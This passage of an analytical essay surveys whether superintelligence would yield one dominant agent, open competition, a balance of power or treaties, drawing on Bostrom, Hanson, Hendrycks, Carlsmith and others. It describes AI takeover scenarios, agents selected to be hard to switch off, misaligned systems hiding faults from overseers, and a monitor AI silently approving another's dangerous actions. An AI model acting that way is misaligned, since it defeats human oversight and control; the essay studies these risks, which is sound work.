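The same belief can make racing look rational. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the general position the "dominance doctrine", in which a state gets superintelligence first and uses it to stop all other AI programmes by force. The idea has spread well beyond philosophy. In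 an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one writer says that learning the term "decisive strategic advantage" helped him make sense of Silicon Valley's views on AI.

To see how the incentive works, suppose two projects are competing and the winner takes everything. A careful winner has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its AI under control, and a hasty one has a 70 per cent chance. If the AI escapes control, both sides lose everything. Each project wins half the time if both take the same care, but a project that hurries alone wins 80 per cent of the time. A project that counts only its own safe victories faces these values:

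| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Project is careful | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Project hurries | 0.56 | 0.35 |

A project does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, yet both do worse when both hurry than when both are careful. This can change if a project also sees some value in a safe victory by its rival. If it values that victory at less than about 41 per cent of its own, it should still always hurry. Above about 81 per cent, it should always be careful, and in between, it should copy its rival. So to justify a race, one has to believe both that the winner takes everything and that the rival's victory would be a good deal worse than one's own. People who expect an authoritarian state to win usually believe the second.

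The winner might also gain less than it hoped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so using them to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that a group that did control a superintelligence would be powerful enough to ignore political checks and balances, and that the winning state might not remain internally stable.

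Some people who take these dangers seriously therefore want to slow the development of superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a group that included two people who wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027* called in July 2026 for measures to spread that development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that delay would give society more time to prepare.

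### Would the leader want to dominate, and could it?

In the 1998 exchange, Nielsen doubted that very intelligent beings would want to dominate. Bostrom rejects the common assumption that high intelligence goes with a "nerdy", unaggressive personality, and the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom* notes that he uses Russell and von Neumann as counterexamples. Their support for a first strike shows that great intelligence is compatible with such a position, but two examples can't show that the combination is common. The better reply to Nielsen is that an agent with no taste for power might still take control to protect whatever else it cared about.

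The number of agents that gain a decisive advantage also matters. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of wanting to use it, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten would. But the later agents would have to overcome earlier superintelligences that had stayed out of politics and might be able to defend themselves well.

More's objection in the same exchange was about ability. He argued that a superintelligence would still depend on money, experiments and slower partners, and he thought a few very fast humanlike minds would make little difference to the world. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. Takahashi gives a physical reason for the dependence on experiments. An agent that wants to exploit new properties of matter has to test them, and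 a simulation detailed enough to replace the test will generally run slower than the real process.

Slow experiments would hold back the leader's rivals too, so they don't by themselves rule out a winner. But they would give the rivals more time to notice what is happening, steal or copy the leader's methods, and join forces.

The need for partners may be less of an obstacle than More believed. Participants in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Sceptics pointed out that the Spaniards also had help from epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge when the war was over. This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would have to do everything itself, but it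 depends on the allies not realising in time what they were helping to bring about.

One estimate in Grace's discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A participant objected that the team would only need to outmatch the armies of the main powers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. By the same arithmetic, a project that started with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of the gain.

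Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in ability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. If a government seized the assets, one power might still prevail, but the company that built the winning machine would not control it.

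## The view that competition would continue and select for expansion

If no agent gets far enough ahead to control the others, they may go on competing. Some writers expect the agents that put the most into growth to end up with most of the resources, even if no person or machine wanted that result. Their argument uses Darwin's reasoning about natural selection, which doesn't depend on biology.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes its conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three, because companies and armies will want agents suited to different jobs, developers will base new versions on old ones, and customers will adopt some agents more than others. The resemblance needn't be exact,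 and biological reproduction isn't required. Web browsers, for example, developed from Mosaic to Chrome within a few decades because users abandoned some and rival companies imitated others.

### The effect of a small handicap

Suppose that one kind of agent spends a tenth of its growth on human welfare and so grows 10 per cent more slowly than the rest. Call these agents generous. They start with 99 per cent of all resources, which is 99 times as much as the others have. After the faster kind has doubled n times, that ratio has fallen to

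99 / 2^(0.1n)

| Doublings of the faster kind | Share held by generous agents | Years at one doubling a year | Years at one doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 98% | 10 | 3 |
| 33 | 91% | 33 | 11 |
| 66 | 50% | 66 | 22 |
| 100 | 9% | 100 | 33 |
| 133 | 1% | 133 | 44 |

The speed of change matters a great deal. In an economy growing 3 per cent a year, the generous agents would take about 1,500 years to fall to half, and many other things could intervene in that time.

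A bigger head start helps only a little. If the generous agents began with 99.9 per cent, their share would fall to half after about 100 doublings instead of 66. How much generosity slows growth matters much more. If it slowed growth by only 1 per cent, their share would take 663 doublings to fall to half from the original starting point, which is more growth than the observable universe could support.

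Sixty-six doublings would multiply resources by nearly 10^20, but the sun gives off only about twenty trillion times as much energy as people now use. If "resources" meant energy, and the agents together started with today's human supply, they would be using the sun's entire output after about 49 doublings. The generous agents would still control about 77 per cent of that energy. To grow further, agents would have to use energy more efficiently, take it from one another, or travel to other stars.

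### Hanson's colonisation model

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how selection would shape interstellar colonists. He wanted to know what a wave of them would look like and whether one might already have passed Earth without leaving obvious traces. The model applies whether the colonists are aliens or our own descendants, and whether or not they are machines.

In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, a colony grows there, and the colony launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Hanson assumes that the colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony can act on its own, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

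A colony chooses which oases to aim for, how long to grow before launching (s), how far its seeds fly (x), how fast they travel (v) and how well protected they are (h). If all the target oases are empty, the number of new colonies it can expect to found is

G = R(s) / (C(v, h) · A(x, v, h))

Here R is the resources the colony has left at launch after building its launch facilities, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. A generation takes a time T of about s + x/v, so a line of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T.

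At the front, selection favours choices that maximise x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If G were above 1, some colonists could give up surplus offspring to launch slightly earlier or fly slightly farther, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1. A colony might then convert everything it had into a million seeds and still leave only one successor on average.

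The same logic applies to how many resources colonists would spend on protecting their seeds. Suppose that one seed in a trillion survives the flight without added protection, and that the risk is the same in each light-year. Halving the risk per light-year would raise the chance of survival to one in a million, so it would be worth spending up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

Small delays add up, and colonists who fall behind the front find more of the oases taken. Hanson calculates that later generations stay longer at each oasis and care less about being near the front, but they still value speed and want to catch up. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth, but they may leave most starlight and most of the mass of the stars alone because projects to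 collect them would yield returns too slowly.

The damage in the model is therefore less complete than the paper's title suggests. Hanson raises the possibility that a slower wave of settlers could follow and use what the first had left, but he does not model it in detail. He calculates that a second wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have reached less than half as much space. However, living things and the thin layer of useful material on a planet's surface might well be among the resources that the first wave used up quickly, so the survival of slower resources would be of little help to anyone who lived there.

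Hanson's result also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. Agents that crossed a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in steps of ten light-years would need about 10,000 generations. If they launched probes directly from home to their final destinations, one generation would be enough, and the founders' values would have much more influence.

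### From colonists to AI agents

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what unrestrained competition might do to people who have become software and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised programs, until a complex and efficient economy runs with nobody conscious left in it. In another, activities such as play and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. People may have kept some of these activities partly because they show off abilities that are hard to fake, but software minds might be able to prove their abilities more directly.

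Competition would eliminate consciousness only if unconscious programs could do the work at least as well, and nobody knows whether they could. It would eliminate leisure under weaker assumptions, namely that leisure uses resources an agent could have put into growth and gives no competitive benefit.

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI agents that companies and governments might deploy. He imagines some users telling their agents never to break the law and others telling theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and will sometimes do better, even if it rarely uses the extra ones. Users also tend to keep an agent that is hard to switch off because so much of their work depends on it. He calls such behaviour "selfish" when it helps the agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends to. A liver fluke, for example, has no intentions, but it does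 well by making an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

The three conditions imply that selection will occur, but not that it will favour selfish agents. Browsers met all three, and on the whole they became faster and safer because users did the selecting. Dog breeders have likewise made dogs much tamer than wolves. Hendrycks answers that people can only reward what looks good to them, so an agent that appears useful may do as well as one that is. This is a serious problem when people can't check the work, and it gets worse as agents start to choose, design and train other agents. His argument is therefore much stronger if AI agents do most of the selecting than if customers and regulators still do. Experiments can test whether present systems behave worse under competitive pressure.

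The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, is more emphatic. Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, quotes remarks Hinton made to Sebastian Mallaby for a book about the search for superintelligence. Hinton said, in cruder words, that people are finished as soon as evolution among AIs begins. He put the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent because he had no idea how to estimate the real number. The quoted remark adds no mechanism to the one Hendrycks describes.

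Hinton also makes the instrumental argument that AI agents will seek power. Selection is a separate reason to expect this behaviour, and it doesn't require agents to reason their way to wanting power. Even if nearly all superintelligences had modest aims, the few that kept expanding could come to hold most of the resources. The case for competition therefore depends less on what a typical superintelligence would want.

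### Where the argument can fail

An equation by the geneticist George Price, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, helps to show what could stop this process. Let z be 1 for a generous agent and 0 for any other, and let w be the factor by which an agent's resources grow in one period. If we weight each agent by its resources, the average of z is simply the share that generous agents hold. In each period it changes by

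Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

The first term measures selection and is negative when generous agents grow more slowly than others. The second measures change within each line of descent, for instance when the copies of a generous agent are less generous than the original. The bar and E both denote averages.

In the worked example, selection reduces the generous agents' share by only 0.07 percentage points during the first doubling. When the two kinds hold equal amounts, it reduces that share by about 1.7 points per doubling. Someone who watched only the early years could easily conclude that the shares weren't changing.

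Selection stops if caring about people no longer slows an agent's growth. A patient agent might achieve this by postponing its generosity, and a group might do so by penalising agents that aren't generous. Selection also stops if all the agents are alike, which exact copying is meant to ensure.

### Growing now and spending later

An agent that cares about people could put everything into growth now and help them later. Until it began to help, it would behave just like an agent that wanted only to grow, so selection would favour neither.

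Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a general form of this idea. Whatever strategy an AI with the wrong goals might use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size could use a matching strategy to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from proofs about games in which one player could adopt any winning strategy the other had. Christiano intends it as an assumption for other arguments, so it still needs its own defence.

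People would first have to be able to copy the strategy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in a comment on the post that an AI which defers to its user's wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as getting resources while staying in control of them. The AI would use everything its rivals knew to judge which resources were worth having. This answers the objection only if people can build an AI that has such good judgement and still leaves them in control, which is a large part of the goal of alignment research.

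The owners also have to be willing to wait. Christiano accepts that people who care less than average about the long run will end up with less influence over it, but he thinks this gives AIs with other goals only a one-time advantage. Dai answers that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

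People can't postpone eating, so some of the spending has to come first. That may be less of a handicap than the worked example suggests. The generous agents lost ground because they gave up a tenth of their growth for ever. Suppose they instead kept their spending on people at its initial amount. If their resources start at 1 and would grow at a rate g without this spending, they now grow as

R(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 · e^(gt)

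In the long run, the agents that support people have nine-tenths of what they would have had if they had spent nothing. Their share of all resources falls from 99 per cent to about 98.9 per cent and stays there. If the initial amount was enough for people to live well, agents could keep providing it through any number of doublings and lose almost none of their share. Their share would keep falling only if the number of people, or what each person received, kept growing along with the economy. This calculation covers only the resources spent on people, and assumes that rivals don't attack them or take the land they live on.

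The waiting must also end, because an agent that can never safely stop competing will never get to help anyone, however good its intentions. Hanson assumes that colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that selection favoured at the front, so they hurry after the wave instead of building anything that lasts. Patient colonists would behave the same way at the front, but those left behind could settle down and use the slow resources for what they had wanted all along. To do this, they would need to keep their original goals through thousands of generations of racing and hold their oases against later arrivals. Hanson's model leaves out differences in the resources needed for defence.

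### Exact copies

Software can copy itself perfectly, and a simple comparison can catch accidental errors. If every agent were an exact copy of a single ancestor, selection would have no differences to act on. But companies and states are now building many different AI systems. If each line copied itself perfectly, the differences between the lines would last forever, and the fastest-growing line would gain on the rest, as in the worked example. In Price's equation, exact copying removes the second term but not the first.

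Exact copying stops selection only if the agents start out alike in whatever affects their growth and don't change themselves afterwards. That is hard for agents that improve themselves and learn from experience, particularly if distant copies face different conditions. A correspondent suggested to Hanson that mutations among fast-moving colonists would produce some that stayed behind as squatters. In an email headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) found this plausible but said it wasn't clear how much mutation there would be.

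A few errors might do little harm. Suppose one copying error produces a line of agents with no generosity that starts with a millionth of all resources. With the same 10 per cent advantage, that line would need about 200 doublings to reach half, far more than the solar system could support. Deliberate redesign is more dangerous, because it can create a much faster-growing competitor in one step.

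### Changing what competition rewards

Agents that care about people could instead make all the others contribute to human welfare too. In the worked example, if every agent had to give up a tenth of its growth for this purpose, the shares would stay at 99 and 1 per cent for ever.

For this to work, enough agents must want the rule, be able to detect breaches, and be strong enough to punish them. The generous agents have ample strength at first, 99 times as much as the others. After 33 doublings they have ten times as much, and after 66 they have no advantage. They would have to act early, when their share had barely changed and the problem was easiest to dismiss. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise argues that the mix of behaviour among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that under some conditions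 only global coordination, in effect a singleton, could prevent the outcomes he feared.

Enforcement is especially hard at a moving frontier. In another message from 1998, Hanson told Dai that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In his model, the front already moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain, so anyone who travels faster leaves fewer than one surviving successor per colony. If a pursuing fleet halved in every generation, it would have to start with about a million seeds for one to arrive after twenty generations. Dai agreed that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. The first colonists would have to bring such a rule with them, because a government back home could not impose it later.

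### A stable number of agents and no place for people

Agents could keep competing without constantly conquering one another. Suppose ten agents have equal resources, none can defeat another, and they share any new resources in proportion to what each spends on growth. If each spends 90 units on growth and 10 on people, each gets 10 per cent of the new resources. If one agent moves the 10 units it spends on people into growth, its share rises to 100/910, or about 11 per cent. The others have the same incentive, and once they have all done the same, each is back at 10 per cent and people get nothing. An agent that then went back to spending 10 units on people would get only about 9 per cent.

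There are still ten agents, and there may never have been a war. The arrangement is stable because no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Hendrycks argues that such an outcome needn't be good even for the agents, which might waste most of their resources on endless arms races.

If the agents learned to cooperate, they would be better off, but people might not be. Hendrycks reviews the ways cooperation evolves in nature and finds that most of them would leave people out. Returning favours would exclude people because they would soon have little to offer, which is also the limit on the trade that Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss. Hendrycks notes that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the cost. Exact copies of an agent would be as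 closely related as possible, so they would have good reason to help each other, but people would hardly count as relatives.

An agent might still treat people well because it is right to do so. Hendrycks says that we can rely on this only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for people, and agents act on them. An agent that acted on such truths would still lose ground to less scrupulous rivals if its good behaviour slowed its growth.

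People might survive in places that the competitors had little reason to fight over. Dai suggested to Hanson that rival regions would concentrate their resources at their borders and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, though he said someone would have to model it to be sure. Moravec's scenario, in which humans keep the Earth, is open to the same doubt. It requires either that the Earth has nothing the competitors want or that one of them can protect it without falling behind.

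## The view that a balance of power would hold

Some writers expect several superintelligences to keep one another in check, and think this would make people safer. The second claim needs its own defence, since the superintelligences might coexist peacefully on terms that exclude people.

### One aligned agent in ten

In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with many than with one. If each new agent has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned and one agent defeats all the others, people are safe about one time in ten. If many agents survive instead, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Even if most agents are misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

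The argument depends on how many advocates people would need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a "critical mass" but don't say how large it is. The table shows the chance of reaching two possible thresholds, assuming each agent's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Number of agents | Chance that at least 5% are aligned | Chance that at least 20% are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
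| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

People are almost certainly safe among a hundred agents if 5 per cent is enough for them, but almost certainly unsafe if they need 20 per cent, in which case they would do better to gamble on a single winner.

The agents' alignment may not be independent either. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the safety of different systems can be correlated even when their developers don't coordinate. If every developer used the same flawed method, all hundred agents might be misaligned, and people would be no safer than with one agent. More variety among the agents would reduce this risk, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it might also make them harder to align with a single strategy.

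A tenth of the agents also might not hold a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", in which the extra constraints on an aligned system make it slightly less capable, but they leave it out of their models. Carlsmith suggests that developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, so the least cautious could end up with the strongest ones. He adds that responsible developers may have better access to resources and talent, which would have the opposite effect.

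An uneven distribution of power could matter more than either effect. Suppose one of a hundred agents holds half of all power and the other 99 share the rest equally. There is a 90 per cent chance that the strongest agent is misaligned, in which case the aligned agents together hold only about 5 per cent of the power.

People's value as allies would depend on how evenly matched the other parties were. If people held 2 per cent of all power and two rival blocs held 49 per cent each, whichever bloc people joined would be the stronger, so both would have reason to seek their support. If the blocs held 60 and 38 per cent, neither would gain much from their help. Small states often have something else to offer, such as a harbour or a vote in an international body, but it isn't clear what people would have that a superintelligence couldn't make for itself or take.

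### Learning from the first failures

Millidge expects people to get more than one attempt at alignment in a world of many agents, because later and better systems would soon overtake a faulty first one. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, without seeing it or its precursors. In practice, a few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced techniques that worked reasonably well.

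Millidge also thinks a world of many agents would make racing less important. A developer that finished a few months or even years behind might lose some of the market but could continue. In the earlier example of two competing projects, each had a reason to hurry because the loser got nothing.

Trial and error works only if people can see the errors and correct them. GPT-4 had little ability to hide its faults strategically, but a superintelligence might be very good at it. Carlsmith argues that more capable systems will be better at predicting which behaviour people would detect, so people may see fewer warning signs even if alignment hasn't improved. An early misaligned agent might also influence the training of its successors, especially if it did much of the research. Many attempts would then help much less than they did with earlier models.

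Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals and sociopaths, who form a significant part of the human population but don't usually dominate or destroy society. If defence is at least as easy as attack and enough of the other agents are aligned, they could contain a rogue agent and eventually shut it down. If attack is much easier, a single rogue might do immense damage or take over. The comparison also assumes that most of the population is law-abiding, whereas in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example nine-tenths of the agents are misaligned.

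Some safety measures would make a balance of power more likely, whether or not it was desirable. Better computer security, for example, makes it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, but Millidge notes that such measures also make it harder for an aligned AI to remove misaligned rivals. He leans towards expecting many agents but says it would be foolhardy to be confident.

### Brin's case for mutual accountability

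The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin wants to use rivalry among AIs to control them. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that the only way people have found to restrain the powerful is to make them compete under rules, as in markets, science, democracy, courts and sport, though this has never worked perfectly. Since people will soon be too slow to catch AIs that cheat, he would reward AIs for exposing one another, for instance with more memory or processing power. Rival AIs might keep up with each other's improvements even as regulators fell behind. According to a commentary published by the Foresight Institute, an earlier version of the idea appears in Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

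The scheme needs AIs that are distinct and roughly equal in strength. Brin proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability keep a "soul kernel", an identifying core, in a particular piece of hardware. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and other AIs could check the kernel and refuse to deal with any AI without one. A less capable AI would need a more capable one to vouch for it. In a blog post, Brin (2023) agrees that competition needs rules and referees.

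Rewarding agents that expose plots might make a conspiracy against people hard to sustain. Suppose people control 100 units of resources, and ten agents could seize them by acting together. If they shared the resources equally, each would get 10. An agent that could count on a reward of 15 for exposing the plot would do better to expose it. The more agents a plot needed, the smaller each one's share would be, and the smaller the reward people would have to offer.

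The scheme works much less well if the ten agents are copies with the same goal. Each would count all 100 units as a gain, so 15 would not be enough to make any of them inform, and people couldn't offer more than 100. Registering the copies separately would not help, because they would still want the same thing, so the scheme needs agents with different goals as well as separate identities.

A plot might also leave no messages for an investigator to find. In a later essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith describes an AI that is supposed to monitor another but approves actions it recognises as dangerous. The two could coordinate this way without communicating, by anticipating each other's behaviour.

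Brin (2024) compares AIs that check one another to lawyers, whom people already hire to oppose other lawyers. But lawyers argue before judges whose decisions the police can enforce. No one could enforce rules on a group of superintelligences in the same way, except the superintelligences themselves. Brin's plan would also require people to keep control of the resources they offered as rewards, and the AIs to trust people to hand them over. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts and hold property, which might provide a basis for that trust. Brin admits that he doesn't know whether his plan will work.

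### What states can tell us

Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) describes two ways states can respond when a rival threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful. They can build up their own strength (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing).

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of the balance of power, argued that states would compete for power even if none of them wanted it for its own sake. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, written towards the end of the Cold War, he starts from the fact that no authority above states can protect them. Each has to provide for its own security, but weapons that make one state feel safer make its neighbours feel threatened. The same could be true of superintelligences that wanted only to survive. However, Waltz thought that war was normal under these conditions, and that the number of great powers affected how often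 it happened.

Waltz considered two great powers safer than several. With several, it is less clear who threatens whom and who should respond, so states are more likely to miscalculate. Allies of similar strength can also drag one another into war. In 1914, Germany had to support Austria-Hungary because losing it would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. With two, each knows that the other is the main danger and that it can't rely on anyone else to deal with that danger. The United States could oppose Britain and France over their attack on Egypt in 1956 because its security didn't depend much on theirs. Two great powers may overreact to each other, but Waltz thought the worst results would be wasted money and perhaps some limited wars.

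Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued instead that a larger number of powers was more stable, partly because states would have more alliances that cut across one another. Statistics on twentieth-century wars give each side some support. Wars tended to be smaller when two powers dominated, but more likely when the major powers were split into two opposing alliances. The second pattern did not appear in the nineteenth century. The long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is only one case, and nuclear weapons may explain it better than the number of powers does.

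If Waltz was right, two is the most stable number of superintelligences. But under the one-in-ten argument, two independent agents would give people little protection, because the chance that at least one is aligned is only 19 per cent. With a hundred agents, at least one is almost certainly aligned, but there are 4,950 pairs that could misjudge each other. Superintelligences might be better than governments at avoiding such mistakes, though each would be trying to understand opponents about as clever as itself.

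### Whether the balance would last

A balance of power can survive some inequality as long as no agent is stronger than all the others combined. Defence also has to be at least as easy as attack, and the weaker agents have to unite before the leader becomes too strong for them.

Millidge expects weaker superintelligences to unite against a leader, as people do in strategy games such as *Civilization*. In these games, a player with more land can support more cities and soldiers, which makes it easier to conquer still more land. A good player soon becomes unstoppable against the computer, but human opponents see this coming and form an alliance against the leader. He thinks superintelligences would do the same unless one of them grew extremely fast. He also says that players in these games usually end up in two evenly matched alliances that fight for the rest of the game. Among superintelligences,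 that outcome would be frightening for anyone living nearby.

How long weaker agents have to stop a leader depends on the speed of change. Suppose the leader holds 30 per cent of all resources and seven rivals hold 10 per cent each. The leader can defeat any one of them, but any four together are stronger. If the rivals' resources grow a fifth more slowly than the leader's, the leader will match all seven combined after its own resources have doubled about six times. The rivals therefore have about six years to stop it if its resources double every year, but only about six months if they double every month.

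States have sometimes failed to unite in time even when change was slow. Waltz notes that several possible enemies find it hard to act together, and that German leaders before both world wars hoped a united opposition would not form. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Superintelligences could presumably negotiate faster than kings and ministers, but they might still disagree about who should fight, since each would be better off if the others weakened themselves to stop the strongest one.

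The more agents there are, the harder it also is for one to defeat all the rest. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of nine rivals would have only a 39 per cent chance of disabling all nine, if the attacks were independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an attacker would have to divide its resources among its targets, and that an agent unsure whether it was ahead would have more reason to defend itself. But if the nine rivals ran similar software, one undiscovered flaw might let the attacker disable them all at once.

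*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* gives another reason to expect a balance. When one agent makes a breakthrough, its rivals only need to find a way to counter it, which usually takes less time than using it to dominate everyone else. That may often be true, but an attack on computer systems could be over before anyone found a counter.

Copying makes the comparison with states less reliable. A conquering state has to control a hostile population, while a superintelligence could put captured computers to work almost immediately. An apparent alliance of many agents might be a single power if they were copies with the same goal. But a superintelligence might survive defeat through hidden backups, and a weaker one might copy a stolen program and catch up much faster than the Soviet Union did after 1945.

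A balance of power is harder to keep stable when the agents improve quickly. The relative strength of states usually changes over decades, which gives rivals time to rearm or find new allies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rapid advances in AI could rupture even the present balance among states. Superintelligences that kept overtaking one another would have to restore their balance much more often, and a single failure might let one agent gain permanent control.

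A balance of power on Earth might also end with one agent controlling most of space. Millidge thinks an agent established in a distant region would be very hard to dislodge, so the first to settle a region would probably keep it. If one agent could stop the others from launching probes for long enough, it might gain nearly all the reachable universe without destroying its rivals. He suggests it might have to keep blocking launches for thousands or even millions of years.

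### What would happen to people

Even a balance that lasted might not protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long, unwinnable wars between superintelligences. The Cold War is a smaller example. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war, but more than two million people died in the Korean War. Waltz considered limited wars a lesser evil than a war between the great powers, but in a conflict between superintelligences, people might be in the position of the Koreans.

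Even a small risk of war between the agents could eventually outweigh the advantage of having many of them. Suppose such wars give people a 2 per cent chance of dying out each year. After 114 years, their chance of having survived is below 10 per cent, the chance they would have had with a single winner. If instead each agent had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a single winner would be safer after only about five years. So the case for a balance gets weaker as alignment gets easier, unless better alignment also makes wars much less likely.

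Rivalry among AIs might protect people from deliberate extermination. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* suggests that if one AI tried to wipe out humanity, others might intervene because they expected it to gain more than they would. This is plausible if only one AI would get the land and energy that people now use, but if all of them could take an equal share, none would have that reason to intervene.

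Carlsmith argues that people could lose control of their future to many misaligned systems as surely as to one. No single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. People could similarly have no real power whether misaligned systems compete, cooperate or do both. He considers humanity's position tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems are misaligned and those systems control most scientific and economic growth. The one-in-ten argument doesn't apply to this case because it depends on some of the systems being aligned.

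In his later essay, Carlsmith considers what happens if people rely on powerful AIs to restrain one another. The AIs might combine against people, but even if they remained enemies, people could be left with no one to defend them. Suppose one company's AI escapes control, and people ask another company's AI to help stop it. The second AI might then stop following instructions for reasons of its own.

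Carlsmith suggests that some of the protection could come from systems with no long-term goals, such as a program that only looks for flaws in code, or from tools whose behaviour people can verify. These would have no reason to join a conspiracy or pursue their own plans. But they could restrain a superintelligence only where defence was so much easier than attack that a weaker system could hold off a stronger one.

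## The view that superintelligences would make agreements with one another

Even when a balance of power holds, each agent has to keep putting resources into weapons and defences. Bostrom notes that arms races use up resources even if nobody goes to war. Some writers therefore expect superintelligences to go beyond deterrence and agree on binding terms, or even join together, because they think every alternative would leave all the agents worse off. If so, a singleton could form by agreement, without one agent conquering the others.

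### Why foresight isn't enough

Two agents that both know how a war between them would end can agree on that result straight away and keep whatever the war would have destroyed. If they agree only on the odds, they can draw lots with those odds instead, as in the earlier example where A had a 70 per cent chance of beating B.

The loser of the draw would still have its weapons, though. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of winning either the draw or a war, and B has a 30 per cent chance. B would accept losing the draw, but A would attack if it lost, and B would survive that attack only 30 per cent of the time. Drawing lots would therefore give B a 9 per cent chance of ending up with the stock, compared with 30 per cent if it fought at the start. An agent good enough to foresee the war would also foresee the betrayal, so B would refuse to draw lots unless A could bind itself to accept the result.

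### A treaty or a merger

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls one solution "unification by treaty". The agents would remain separate but agree on matters such as borders, permitted weapons and who may settle which parts of space, and an enforcer would punish any agent that broke the rules. States have no such enforcer above them, but superintelligences might be able to build one. Bostrom describes a machine that would enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so its subjects would hardly notice it from day to day. He expects better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, to make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder singletons that need strong central control.

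The enforcer would have to be strong enough to defeat any party that cheated, so none of the parties could resist it. They would need to be very sure of its goals before they built it. People face the same alignment problem, although superintelligences might be much better at solving it.

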